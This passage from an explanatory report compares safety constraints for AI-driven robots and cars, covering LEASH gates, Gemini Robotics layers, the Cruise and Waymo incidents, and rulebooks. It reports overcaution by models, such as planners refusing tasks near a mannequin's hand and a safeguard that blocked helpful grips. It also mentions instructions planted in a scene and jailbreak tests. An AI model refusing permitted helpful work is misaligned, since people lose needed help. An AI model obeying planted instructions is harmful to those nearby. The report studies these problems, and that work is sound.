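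A Jev call takes about 1.5 to 2 s. If Jev monitored a moving arm with back-to-back 2 s calls, its response could come 4 s late. LEASH avoids this by keeping the arm still during each check.

### What LEASH changed

Zhu and colleagues tested LEASH on their own benchmark, RoboRisk, which has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical arm. They ran each simulated task three times and each physical task once. People judged every run, counting it as harmful if it caused damage or probably would have without intervention, for example when the arm carried a knife over someone's hand.

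The six models tested as planners were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and xAI's Grok 4.7. A safe success usually means the robot arm completed the task without harm, but for a dangerous task it means the robot arm refused or stopped in time.

| Planner | Harmful runs, without LEASH | Harmful runs, with LEASH | Safe successes, without LEASH | Safe successes, with LEASH |
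|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulation (276 runs)** | | | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 79.0% | 80.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 72.1% | 78.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | 23.2% | 51.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| **Physical arm (13 runs)** | | | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 | 0 | 6 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
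| Grok 4.7 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 7 |

Every planner became safer and more successful with LEASH. The physical test is small, though. A robot that harmed something in one run in five would have about a 5% chance of getting through 13 runs without harm.

It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the gates, because the planners in the runs without LEASH lacked both the gates and the 13 written rules. Because of the cost, Zhu and colleagues did not test the rules without the gates. Their records show that the task gate blocked only about half of the unsafe goals in simulation. Astra and Sol themselves refused the remaining tasks that were dangerous from the outset. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the planner is responsible for most of the safety.

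More than 99.9% of the actions that the action and commit gates approved for Astra and Sol were safe. This figure partly reflects the planners, because a gate that approved everything would also score well if its planner rarely proposed anything dangerous. When Luna was the planner, at least 25 unsafe actions got past the action gate. A high percentage can also still mean many errors if a robot acts often. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, point out that a robot making 10,000 movements a day still makes 100 mistakes a day if it gets 99% of them right. At 99.9%, it would make ten.

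RoboRisk divides its tasks into five kinds. The table gives the share of harmful runs in simulation, without and then with LEASH.

| Kind of task | Example | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instruction | Put a phone in a bowl of water | 11.5% → 0% | 2.3% → 1.1% |
| Safe goal, dangerous route | Move a cup past a laptop | 31.7% → 0% | 22.2% → 9.5% |
| Hazard that appears during the task | A cat jumps into the basket the arm is about to fill | 2.2% → 0% | 17.8% → 20.0% |
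| Instruction planted in the scene | A note tells the robot to hand someone a knife | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Danger known from an earlier step | Put a pan that has just been heated into someone's hands | 0% → 0% | 2.2% → 0% |

Without LEASH, both planners did worst on tasks where the goal was safe but the obvious route was not. Astra caused harm in 20 of these 63 runs and left 7 unfinished. With LEASH it caused no harm but left 25 unfinished, so most of the gain in safety came with tasks the robot did not complete. In the tasks that depended on an earlier step, Astra caused no harm even without LEASH, but its safe successes fell from 30 of 45 runs to 22 with LEASH.

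When Zhu and colleagues used a slower model, GPT-6 Luna, instead of Jev to review Astra's actions, there was again no harm. Safe successes rose to 88.4% overall, and from 60% to 87% in tasks with a dangerous route. But each review took about 12 s, which they considered too slow for regular use.

LEASH did not help Gemini with hazards that appeared during the task. Gemini caused harm in 8 of 45 such runs without LEASH and in 9 with it. The gates review a long action only at its start and before a release or a pour, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that other hazards during the action go unmonitored.

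### The cost in time

LEASH raised the average length of a simulated run by 1.66%, from 245.21 s to 249.28 s, for Astra and Sol together. A task involves ten or more gate calls, which would take at least 15 s, so the rest of the run must have become shorter on average, perhaps because the task gate ended some dangerous tasks before the planner started work.

The percentage is small mainly because the robot is already so slow. It takes about four minutes to do jobs such as moving a cup, so an extra second or two before each movement makes little difference. A drone flying at 5 m/s would travel 7.5 to 10 m during a single gate call.

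### Robots that would not work near a hand

Astra, Sol, Opus and Gemini, when run with LEASH, each failed to complete the same 2 of the 13 physical tasks. These were the only two that began with a mannequin's hand on the table. In one, the arm had to move a cleaver around the hand, and in the other it had to deliver a small knife to the hand. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the hand with a phone or a power strip, the same models started work immediately.

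Astra and Sol had rarely declined such tasks in simulation. Zhu and colleagues call this difference the *Human-Presence Gap* and suspect that built-in safety rules cause it. The models also avoided these two tasks without LEASH, so the gates did not cause their caution. This caution prevents harm, but a robot that will not work near a person is of little use in a kitchen or a hospital.

Grok, by contrast, hit the table and its own wrist camera, and Zhu and colleagues attribute part of the harm it caused to unstable motion. A gate that checks whether an action makes sense cannot ensure that the arm carries it out accurately, so a robot also needs safeguards closer to its motors.

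### The layers in Gemini Robotics 2

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, divides the work between a vision-language-action model (VLA) that moves the robot and a reasoning model called Gemini Robotics ER 2. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) says that developers can connect ER 2 to any VLA or navigation program, which ER 2 then uses as a tool. ER 2 plans the next step while the VLA carries out the current one, so the robot does not have to stop between steps to plan.

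ER 2 can also order a halt. Hansen and Xu report that it stopped a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and let it resume only when the area was clear. Parada (2026) notes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that stopping when someone comes too close is a key requirement of the safety standards for robots that work alongside people.

This does not make ER 2 a certified safety device. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which covers the previous generation, describes a similar halt as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The ER 2 model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids using the model in safety-critical work, including any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone.

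Timing is one reason for caution. Hansen and Xu tested how precisely ER 2 could find the moment in a video when something important happens, such as the point at which to stop pouring coffee. Its average error was 0.96 s, in which time an arm moving at 1 m/s covers almost a metre. A separation formula also needs an upper limit on the error, which an average does not provide.

For robots that run a VLA on their own hardware, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) recommends three layers:

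- A reasoning model handles *semantic safety*, which concerns what an action means in its setting.
- Low-level controllers plan paths without collisions and manage balance and force.
- Safety mechanisms specific to the robot's hardware sit underneath.

This advice is consistent with the case for keeping some safety functions outside the model. The lower layers also have to carry out the supervisor's commands. If ER 2 commands a humanoid to halt in mid-stride, for example, a balance controller must bring the robot to a stable position, or the robot may fall on the person the halt was meant to protect.

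Google DeepMind compares its safety layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but an accident happens only if the holes line up. The comparison depends on the layers failing for different reasons, which they may not do if they share a camera.

### The ASIMOV tests

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks measure whether a model is a good enough judge of physical danger to supervise a robot. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which has three parts:

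- 319 written scenarios, based on injury reports from US hospitals, test whether a model recognises a risk, its severity and the effect of a proposed action.
- 287 generated videos show a safe situation becoming dangerous. The model must identify the risk and the last moment at which a robot could still prevent the injury.
- 164 images come with a limit on the robot's body, such as a maximum load of 20 kg. The model must point to objects that the robot can handle.

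The best models of September 2025 named the right injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios on average, but did worse with videos. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed the last safe moment within 0.75 s of the human answer on average, and within 0.5 s in 56% of the videos. In the image test, models broke the stated limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Models have improved since then, and Hansen and Xu report significant gains for ER 2 in following physical safety constraints.

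Jindal and colleagues also found that smaller, faster models generally scored lower than larger ones, a difference they call a *latency gap*. In the written scenarios, GPT-5 mini was 20% less accurate than GPT-5 at recognising the risk. All the models respected the robot's limits better when they had more time to reason. Choosing a supervisor with better judgement therefore tends to increase L, as it did when Luna replaced Jev in LEASH.

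ASIMOV-Agentic, released with Gemini Robotics 2, tests the supervisor's role more directly. According to Parada, it measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls that involve the VLA, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. *ARC* (2026), which proposes its own system for certifying robots, objects that the benchmark tests a model rather than a complete robot. A good score does not establish what a particular robot may safely do at a particular site.

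Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as the company's most capable VLA, with better dexterity, reliability and safety. The company also released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a test of whether robots resist instructions meant to bypass their safeguards. *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports 99.5% resistance for Gemini 4 Argon. In RoboRisk, the same model never followed a planted instruction, but it caused harm in about a fifth of the runs in which a hazard appeared during the task. A model that resists malicious instructions may therefore still fail to notice a physical change, such as a hand moving.

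### The argument from context

The main argument for putting a reasoning model in charge of safety is that danger depends on the setting. Alexander Robey, George Pappas and colleagues make this case in the journal *Science Robotics*. As Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) describes it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Chatbots can usually treat certain requests, such as for instructions to build a bomb, as dangerous everywhere.
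2. Whether a robot's action is dangerous often depends on the setting, as with Barez's kettle.
3. Older robots could shut down at preset limits because their designers could anticipate most risks. Robots controlled by AI models face new instructions and changing surroundings, so their designers cannot.
4. Physical actions involve momentum and can have irreversible effects, so it may be too late to correct a mistake.
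5. A robot's safety system must therefore reason about context.

RoboRisk supports the second premise. A robot arm can avoid every collision along its path and still drip milk onto a power strip. The third premise applies to homes and hospitals more than to factories.

The conclusion is less well supported than the premises. The premises show that a safety system must respond to its surroundings, but it can often do so without reasoning. For example, a laser scanner can use a fixed rule to slow a robot arm when someone approaches. Reasoning becomes necessary when the danger depends on something that simple sensors do not measure, such as whether a kettle has just boiled or whether a child might swallow a small object.

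A second objection is that the supervisor may respond too late. Suppose that a robot is pouring boiling water and a child's hand, 20 cm from the stream, moves towards it at 1 m/s. The hand reaches the water in 0.2 s. A supervisor that can be 1.5 s late may identify the danger perfectly and still fail to prevent the burn, and more careful reasoning would delay it further. Under the fourth premise, the robot has even less time to respond, because momentum uses up part of the 0.2 s.

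Robey, Pappas and colleagues recommend combining a supervisor with explicit written rules for the model, safety checks at several stages and training data that includes information about safety. Part of the reasoning then happens in training, before the robot has to act, although RoboHarm showed that restraint learned in training can carry over unevenly to a robot. The objection therefore limits what anyone can expect from reasoning at the moment of danger, but it does not refute the argument from context.

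### Slow judgement that sets a fast filter

A compromise is to let the slow supervisor choose the settings of a fast filter. Suppose the supervisor recognises that the robot is holding a freshly boiled kettle. It sets the filter to keep the kettle at least 40 cm from any hand and to move it no faster than 0.2 m/s. When the robot puts down the kettle and picks up a box of tissues, the supervisor reduces the distance to 5 cm and raises the speed limit. The filter applies the current limits in every control cycle, for which it needs the positions of the hands but not the reasons for the limits.

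AEGIS, the filter for robot arms, already divides the work in a similar way. A vision-language model chooses the object that the fast filter must avoid.

The division also lets the machine move faster. Suppose an arm can brake at 2 m/s² and has half a metre of clear space. If its only protection is a supervisor that can be 1.5 s late, the arm must stay below about 0.32 m/s to be sure of stopping within that space. With a filter that reacts in 0.01 s, it can move at about 1.4 m/s.

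The supervisor's limit of T + L still applies to the settings. A person who enters through a door 3 m away and walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s reaches it after 1.9 s. A supervisor that is 1.5 s late changes the settings barely in time, leaving the robot 0.4 s to respond. If the door is 2 m away, the person reaches the robot after 1.25 s, before the settings change.

Engineers can reduce this risk by making strict settings the default. The filter would tighten its limits as soon as anything changed, and loosen them only after a new approval. Each approval could also expire after a second or two, much as a lease in LEASH covers only one action. A robot that lost its connection to its cloud supervisor would then return to the strict settings.

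These defaults protect against a late answer but not a wrong one. If the supervisor mistakes the full kettle for an empty one, the filter will enforce the wrong distance, 5 cm. Strict defaults also slow the robot whenever the supervisor falls behind, which could be most of the time in a busy kitchen where something changes every few seconds.

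## When a rigid constraint does harm

Fixed rules, filters and trained reflexes all settle at least part of a decision before the agent meets the situation. A common objection to this runs as follows:

1. Nobody can list in advance every situation that a machine will meet.
2. A fixed constraint responds in the same way to all of them.
3. In some of the unlisted situations, that response is worse than no response.
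4. A machine with a fixed constraint will therefore sometimes cause harm that it would not have caused without one.

If the premises are true, so is the conclusion. But that does not mean engineers should remove the constraint, because it may prevent far more harm than it causes.

### The robotaxi that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in the next lane. The taxi braked, hit her at about 30 km/h, ran over her with one wheel and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later it set off again to pull over, and it dragged her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h.

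The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software either pulled the car over or kept it still after a collision, depending on who or what was involved, which part of the car took the impact, and how severe the collision seemed. Just before this impact, the pedestrian was so low and so close that the car's laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact instead of a frontal one, and it pulled the car over instead of making an emergency stop. The car had already stopped in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to end up, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane.

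The crash supports the premise that nobody can list every situation. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) notes that Cruise staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". Cruise later estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over 5 million miles by then, so they had a 5% to 39% chance of having one. At that rate, a fleet that drove a billion miles a year would have 10 to 100 such collisions annually.

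However, a rule can cover a situation that nobody has listed. In the last second before the impact, the software kept losing track of the pedestrian, but the car braked anyway because something was in the road ahead. A similarly general rule ended the dragging. One wheel slipped against the pedestrian's body, and the mismatch between the wheels triggered a fallback for degraded driving, which stopped the car. Without that fallback, the car might have dragged her for up to 30 m. Neither rule required the software to recognise a trapped person. The decision to pull over did depend on correctly identifying what had just happened, which the software failed to do.

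The crash also supports the premise that a fixed response can be worse than none, since the pedestrian would have been better off if the car had stayed where it was. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without investigating. The remedies, however, are also fixed rules. Koopman recommends that after a collision a car wait briefly for remote staff and not move until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and wrote an update that would have kept the car still. Its remote staff connected to the car within 5 s of the impact, when the car was already moving. The car had been stationary and had no deadline, so it gained almost nothing by setting off at once.

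### Choosing a fallback

The self-driving industry calls the state that a car should reach when it cannot continue a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman objects that the name promises too much. The term only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and some other action may be safer. Cruise defined five levels of fault, each with its own fallback:

| Level | Condition of the car | Fallback |
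|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless fault | Keep working until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Fault that the car can tolerate | Finish the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and return to base |
| 3 | Fault that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pull over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow down gradually while steering out of places such as junctions, then stop |
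| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the current lane |

These levels rank what the car can still do and give engineers little information about what its surroundings require. An undamaged car may need to stay still because someone is underneath it, and a badly damaged one may need to move because it has stopped on a railway crossing.

Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out that stopping a physical action halfway can create new risks. A robot arm that halts while lowering a heavy part, for example, leaves the part hanging in the air. Gill-Lakhowal recommends that engineers approve in advance how the robot will exit the task, then test it by withdrawing its permission to act at random moments and comparing what it does with the plan. Random timing matters because a fallback that is safe at the start of a movement may be dangerous in the middle. Engineers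 should also record how long the withdrawal takes to reach the motors.

Public pressure also affects which fallbacks engineers choose. Before the crash, critics had complained that robotaxis were stopping and blocking San Francisco's streets. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have encouraged Cruise to get its cars out of traffic quickly after a collision. Two years later, another company's cars caused problems in the same city by remaining stopped.

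### A rule that suits one car but not a fleet

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. It affected up to 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and videos showed driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

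Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn, and sometimes send a request for confirmation before crossing. Waymo introduced these confirmation checks as a precaution when it had few cars on the road, and they worked well in smaller power cuts. During this larger one, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some of the delayed cars added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service and told its cars to pull over and park.

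Such a system can fail suddenly. If 20 people answer the requests and each answer takes 30 s, they can handle 40 requests a minute. When the cars send 10 a minute, hardly any car has to wait. When they send 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute, so after half an hour 600 requests are waiting and a new one waits 15 minutes.

Waymo's engineers had foreseen dark traffic lights, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday, but the engineers had not prepared for so many requests at once. A list of situations can therefore be complete for a single car and still leave out what happens when the whole fleet meets one of them at the same time.

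Identical responses are also more dangerous in a fleet. At a dark junction, cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same time, whereas human drivers' mistakes vary in kind and timing. According to a comment published by Stanford CIS, an internet law centre at Stanford University, some of the robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent.

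A rule can respond differently if it has another input, which is the usual reply to the premise about identical responses. Waymo, for example, is giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. But engineers have to know which input is missing, and Waymo found out from the San Francisco power cut. Koopman, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), argues that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. That would be a harder test, because an earthquake could block roads and cut the cars' connection to remote staff as well as the power.

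### The freezing robot

A constraint can also be so cautious that it leaves the agent with no permitted action. In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described this *freezing robot problem* in robots that travel through crowds. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the robot's planning software classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

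Trautman and Krause found that poor predictions and uncertainty have little to do with why the robot can't get through. The more obvious explanation is that it keeps clear of everywhere people might go, but a fixed distance can block it even without that extra caution. Suppose a robot is 0.5 m wide and must stay 0.4 m from each person, so it needs a gap of 1.3 m. If the people in front of it are walking 1 m apart, no gap is wide enough, even if the software predicts every step perfectly.

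People get through dense crowds because others make room for them. If the people on either side of a 1 m gap each move aside by 15 cm, the gap widens to 1.3 m and the robot fits. But a robot that predicts people's paths first and then plans around them ignores how its own movements could change those paths. Nearly every system built before 2010 worked this way, according to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017). *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* argues that a robot can avoid freezing if it anticipates this cooperation, and develops a statistical model in which people and the robot cooperate to avoid collisions.

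The original robot kept its distance without needing people to move out of its way, as long as it predicted their paths correctly. The cooperative robot relies on people stepping aside, and someone looking at a phone may not. Engineers accept similar assumptions elsewhere. For example, the RSS formula for cars assumes that the driver in front won't brake harder than a set limit.

*Don't Risk It!* (2026) reports that conventional planners still turn moving people into barriers that the robot cannot pass, because they mark a zone around each person as blocked. The paper's method, DRIP, instead uses laser readings to estimate the range of risks along each of several candidate paths. In simulated crowds, DRIP succeeded more often than two conventional planners and a learned one, and it worked on several real robots. However, it can choose only from a fixed set of paths, which restricts it in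 tight spaces. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) adds that many demonstrations in dense crowds do not report tests at controlled densities, or at densities higher than those used in development. A robot that moves smoothly through a demonstration may therefore still freeze in a denser crowd.

Freezing is sometimes only a nuisance, as when Lee's drone ran out of time because its filter kept interrupting it. It can also be dangerous, for example if a robot stops in a doorway that people need to get through.

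### Acting at the last moment

The US Air Force had a similar problem with constraints that acted too early. Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, unconscious or concentrating on something else. The first safety systems had to warn pilots early enough for them to react, so the warnings often went to pilots who had the aircraft under control. Griffin, Turner and colleagues explain in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (2012) that pilots learned to ignore the warnings. Some pilots switched the systems off, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and a leader of the later project said that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed.

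The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of the aircraft itself. Its first version, in the mid-1980s, protected a test aircraft during trials of an automated attack system. It now works as a last-resort filter on the pilot's own commands. Griffin and colleagues list its three main requirements in order of priority:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere with the pilot's mission.
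3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

When two requirements conflict, the one with higher priority applies. Auto GCAS therefore stays inactive when a recovery might endanger the aircraft or keep the pilot from carrying out the mission, even though its purpose is to prevent collisions.

The software repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover immediately, by rolling until its wings were level and then pulling up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity). It also scans a digital map of the terrain ahead, divides the scanned area into strips across the flight path, and builds a simple profile of the ground from the highest point in each strip. If the predicted path touches this profile, the software takes over and flies the recovery.

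An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 200 m/s loses 100 m of height every second. In a 5 g pull-up, gravity cancels about 1 g, leaving about 4 g to bend the path upwards, so the aircraft loses roughly another 140 m before it levels out. If we ignore the time needed to roll and to build up the pull, an automatic system can wait until the aircraft is about 140 m above flat ground. A warning that gave the pilot 2 s to react would have to sound at 340 m. A pilot who always pulled up at 250 m would hear a false warning on every dive but never trigger the automatic system.

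Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, describes NASA's plan for flight-testing the system. The engineers measured the margin in seconds, because a given height leaves much less time in a steep dive than in a shallow one. The first runs had to leave at least 4 s to spare, and selected later runs went down to 3, 2 and finally 1.5 s. Earlier development had included more than 2,500 automatic recoveries. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions in the F-16.

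Auto GCAS works in unusually favourable conditions because mountains do not move, engineers can map them beforehand, and climbing is nearly always safe. A robot in a crowd has none of these advantages. Auto GCAS also acts late, so a fault in the map or the navigation system could leave too little time to recover. The software therefore monitors its own components and checks that a recovery is safe before it takes over. If that check fails, the pilot flies without automatic protection.

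### When every option breaks a rule

The priority list in Auto GCAS settles conflicts between three requirements. A self-driving car has many more, and sometimes it can't satisfy even the most important one. Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal* quotes the engineer Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn on this problem. If the car treats "do not hit anyone" as an absolute constraint and a collision is unavoidable, its planner finds no solution, but the car still has to act.

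Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, propose a method that always gives an answer. In a *rulebook*, each rule is a function that takes a possible outcome and returns a number. Zero means that the outcome complies with the rule, and a higher number means a worse violation. Engineers then rank the rules. Two rules can also be tied, or the rulebook can leave their order open. Outcome A is at least as good as outcome B if

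for every rule that A violates more than B, there is a higher-ranked rule that A violates less than B.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s when a pedestrian steps out, and she is 20 m away by the time the car can respond. Braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 25 m to stop, so it would hit her at 8.9 m/s. It could instead swerve round her, crossing a double line by 1 m.

The top rule, one of Censi and colleagues' examples, measures the kinetic energy that a collision transfers to people. If the pedestrian weighs 70 kg and the impact brings her up to the car's speed, braking scores ½ × 70 × 8.9², or about 2.8 kilojoules (kJ). The lower rule measures how far the car crosses the line, as in an example from *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021). If the car crashes head-on into an equally heavy oncoming car, with both travelling at 20 m/s and each carrying one 70 kg person, each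 person's body has to absorb 14 kJ.

| Option | Energy to people, other lane empty | Energy to people, car approaching | Distance over the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 2.8 kJ | 2.8 kJ | 0 m |
| Swerve | 0 kJ | 28 kJ | 1 m |
| Drive on without braking | 14 kJ | 14 kJ | 0 m |

If the other lane is empty, the car should swerve, because the top rule takes priority over not crossing the line. If another car is approaching in that lane, the car should brake. The planner never has to report failure, because it only needs to find the least bad outcome.

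The more common approach is to multiply each violation by a weight and add the results. With 1 point per kilojoule and 5 points per metre over the line, braking scores 2.8 and swerving into the empty lane scores 5, so the car would hit the pedestrian rather than cross the line. Raising the first weight to 2 fixes this case because braking then scores 5.6. But if she is 22 m away, the braking car would hit her at 6.9 m/s and transfer 1.7 kJ. That scores only 3.4, so the car would again brake rather than swerve. A higher weight narrows the range of injuries the car would cause to avoid crossing the line, but can't eliminate it.

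Ranking rules also lets different people set different priorities. In Slutsky's example, the law puts avoiding harm to people and property first but lets manufacturers decide whether staying in lane matters more than staying away from the kerb. Censi and colleagues prove that manufacturers can add such priorities, or add new rules at the bottom of the ranking, without reversing any of the original rulebook's strict preferences.

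Rulebooks also cause problems, because a strict ranking lets the smallest difference in the top rule override everything below it. Real cars have to compare risks instead of certain outcomes, and almost every journey carries some risk of injury. If the top rule were to minimise that risk, the best plan would be not to drive at all, which is the same failure as the freezing robot. Engineers could treat any risk below a threshold as zero, but then they have to choose the threshold. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends rulebooks to uncertain outcomes.

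The choice of measure can matter as much as the ranking. Measuring a crash by its kinetic energy ignores seat belts and airbags, so it may overstate how bad a head-on crash is compared with hitting a pedestrian. Censi and colleagues also describe a rulebook that puts avoiding collisions that are the car's fault above avoiding those that someone else causes. A car following it would accept a severe crash caused by another driver to avoid a minor one that was its own fault. Many people would reject that priority, but they can read it in the rulebook, whereas it would be hidden in a set of weights.

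The ranking is fixed in advance, but the car has to make its predictions as it drives. In the example, the car would reach the pedestrian in 1 s if it did not slow down. In that time it has to check whether the other lane is empty and still have time to swerve.

### Safeguards that also block help

A robot can also cause harm by failing to act. Xie, Rice and Correll (2025) tested whether a safeguard against harmful contact with people also prevents helpful contact in *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*. They gave pictures to three vision-language models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 Mini) and asked what forces a robot should apply.

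The tasks came in pairs that used the same picture. The requests were to set or break a dislocated wrist, to massage or strangle a neck, and to make a surgical incision or stab a man. The safeguard added Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics to the prompt, along with an instruction to provide no motion plan if the model might be violating it. The law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to allow harm through inaction. A second experiment, on how firmly a robot should grip a wrist or neck, included gentler tasks such as checking for a fracture.

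| Requests for which the model supplied enough force to count | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful movements | 53% | 19% |
| Helpful movements | 50% | 38% |
| Harmful grips | 67% | 1.7% |
| Helpful grips | 91% | 45% |

The safeguard's effect varied widely around the average, by model and by movement. Claude went from providing 73% of the helpful grips to none, while GPT-4.1 Mini still provided all of them. Among the helpful movements, the safeguard made no difference to the neck massage but reduced wrist-setting from 67% to 53% and the incision from 49% to 30%.

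The safeguard's wording partly explains the result. The law forbids harm through inaction, but the prompt's only fallback was to do nothing, which also harms someone with a dislocated wrist. The prompt gave the models no way to weigh the harm of acting against the harm of doing nothing, and no alternative such as using less force or calling a doctor.

These models are now old, and no robot carried out the plans. A response counted as helpful if it contained enough force, whether or not that force would have helped. Xie and colleagues chose a deliberately simple safeguard. But the same kind of problem occurs with newer models on a real robot. In the LEASH tests, the planners would not move a knife near a mannequin's hand.

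Whether the safeguard is worthwhile depends on how common each kind of request is. Suppose a care robot receives 100 helpful requests to grip someone for every harmful one. On the figures above, the safeguard prevents 0.65 harmful grips and 46 helpful ones, or about 71 helpful grips for each harmful one. That could be worthwhile if the harmful grip would have strangled someone and the helpful ones could wait for a nurse, but it would not be if the patient had nobody else to help.

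### The break-even sum

The same reasoning applies to any constraint. It is worth having, on average, if

share of harm prevented × probability of harm × size of harm > rate of false interventions × cost of each.

Suppose that without a constraint, a harm of 1,000 units occurs once in 10,000 runs, and the constraint prevents 90% of it. The constraint then prevents an average of 0.9 × 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.09 units of harm per run. If it intervenes falsely in 2% of runs and each false intervention does 1 unit of harm, it causes 0.02 units per run and is clearly worthwhile. If each false intervention does 5 units of harm, it causes 0.10 units per run and does slightly more harm than good. The constraint breaks even when each false intervention does 4.5 units of harm.

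| Situation | Saved per run | Lost per run | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| False interventions cost 1 each | 0.09 | 0.02 | +0.07 |
| False interventions cost 5 each | 0.09 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Cost 5 each, but in only 0.5% of runs | 0.09 | 0.025 | +0.065 |
| Cost 1 each, but harm arises once in 100,000 runs | 0.009 | 0.02 | −0.011 |

Rare harms make the decision difficult. In the last row, a tenfold error in the probability turns a good constraint into a bad one, and Cruise's own estimate for its dragging accident covered a tenfold range.

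The argument from unforeseen cases concerns situations in which the constraint itself causes serious harm, which must also be counted against it. If it causes a harm of 1,000 units once in 100,000 runs, that adds an average of 0.01 units of harm per run, and the constraint in the first row is still worth having. That constraint prevents such a harm in 9 runs in 100,000, and it would stop being worthwhile only if it caused one in more than 7 runs in 100,000. The argument's premises can therefore all be true of a constraint that engineers should keep.

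The sum is right only if each stopped taxi does the same harm however many others stop with it, and the San Francisco power cut shows that this may not be true. One stopped taxi is a small inconvenience, but hundreds that stop at the same time can block a city. An average of 2% could mean that a few cars stop every day or that the whole fleet stops for a week each year, and these would do very different amounts of harm.

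Like the weighted sums that rulebooks replace, it also places injuries and delays on a single scale. A designer who ranked safety strictly first would ignore false interventions. But Auto GCAS ranks non-interference above preventing collisions, and its predecessors show why this ranking can save more lives. If false interventions annoy people so much that they switch the constraint off in a third of the runs where they need it, the saving drops from 0.09 to 0.06.

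## How inputs during operation deceive or change a constraint

The break-even sum assumes that a constraint receives accurate information and keeps the limit its designers gave it. Either assumption can fail while the agent is running. Suppose a robot arm must stop whenever a hand is within 40 cm, and a hand is 30 cm away. The arm keeps moving if a faulty sensor measures the distance as 60 cm, or if the sensor correctly measures 30 cm but the limit has dropped to 20 cm.

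A *deceived constraint* gives the wrong result because it receives false information, such as the reading of 60 cm. Its boundary between allowed and forbidden is still at 40 cm. An *altered constraint* has a boundary that has moved, in this example to 20 cm. The difference matters because a better sensor fixes a deceived constraint but not an altered one, which already had the right reading.

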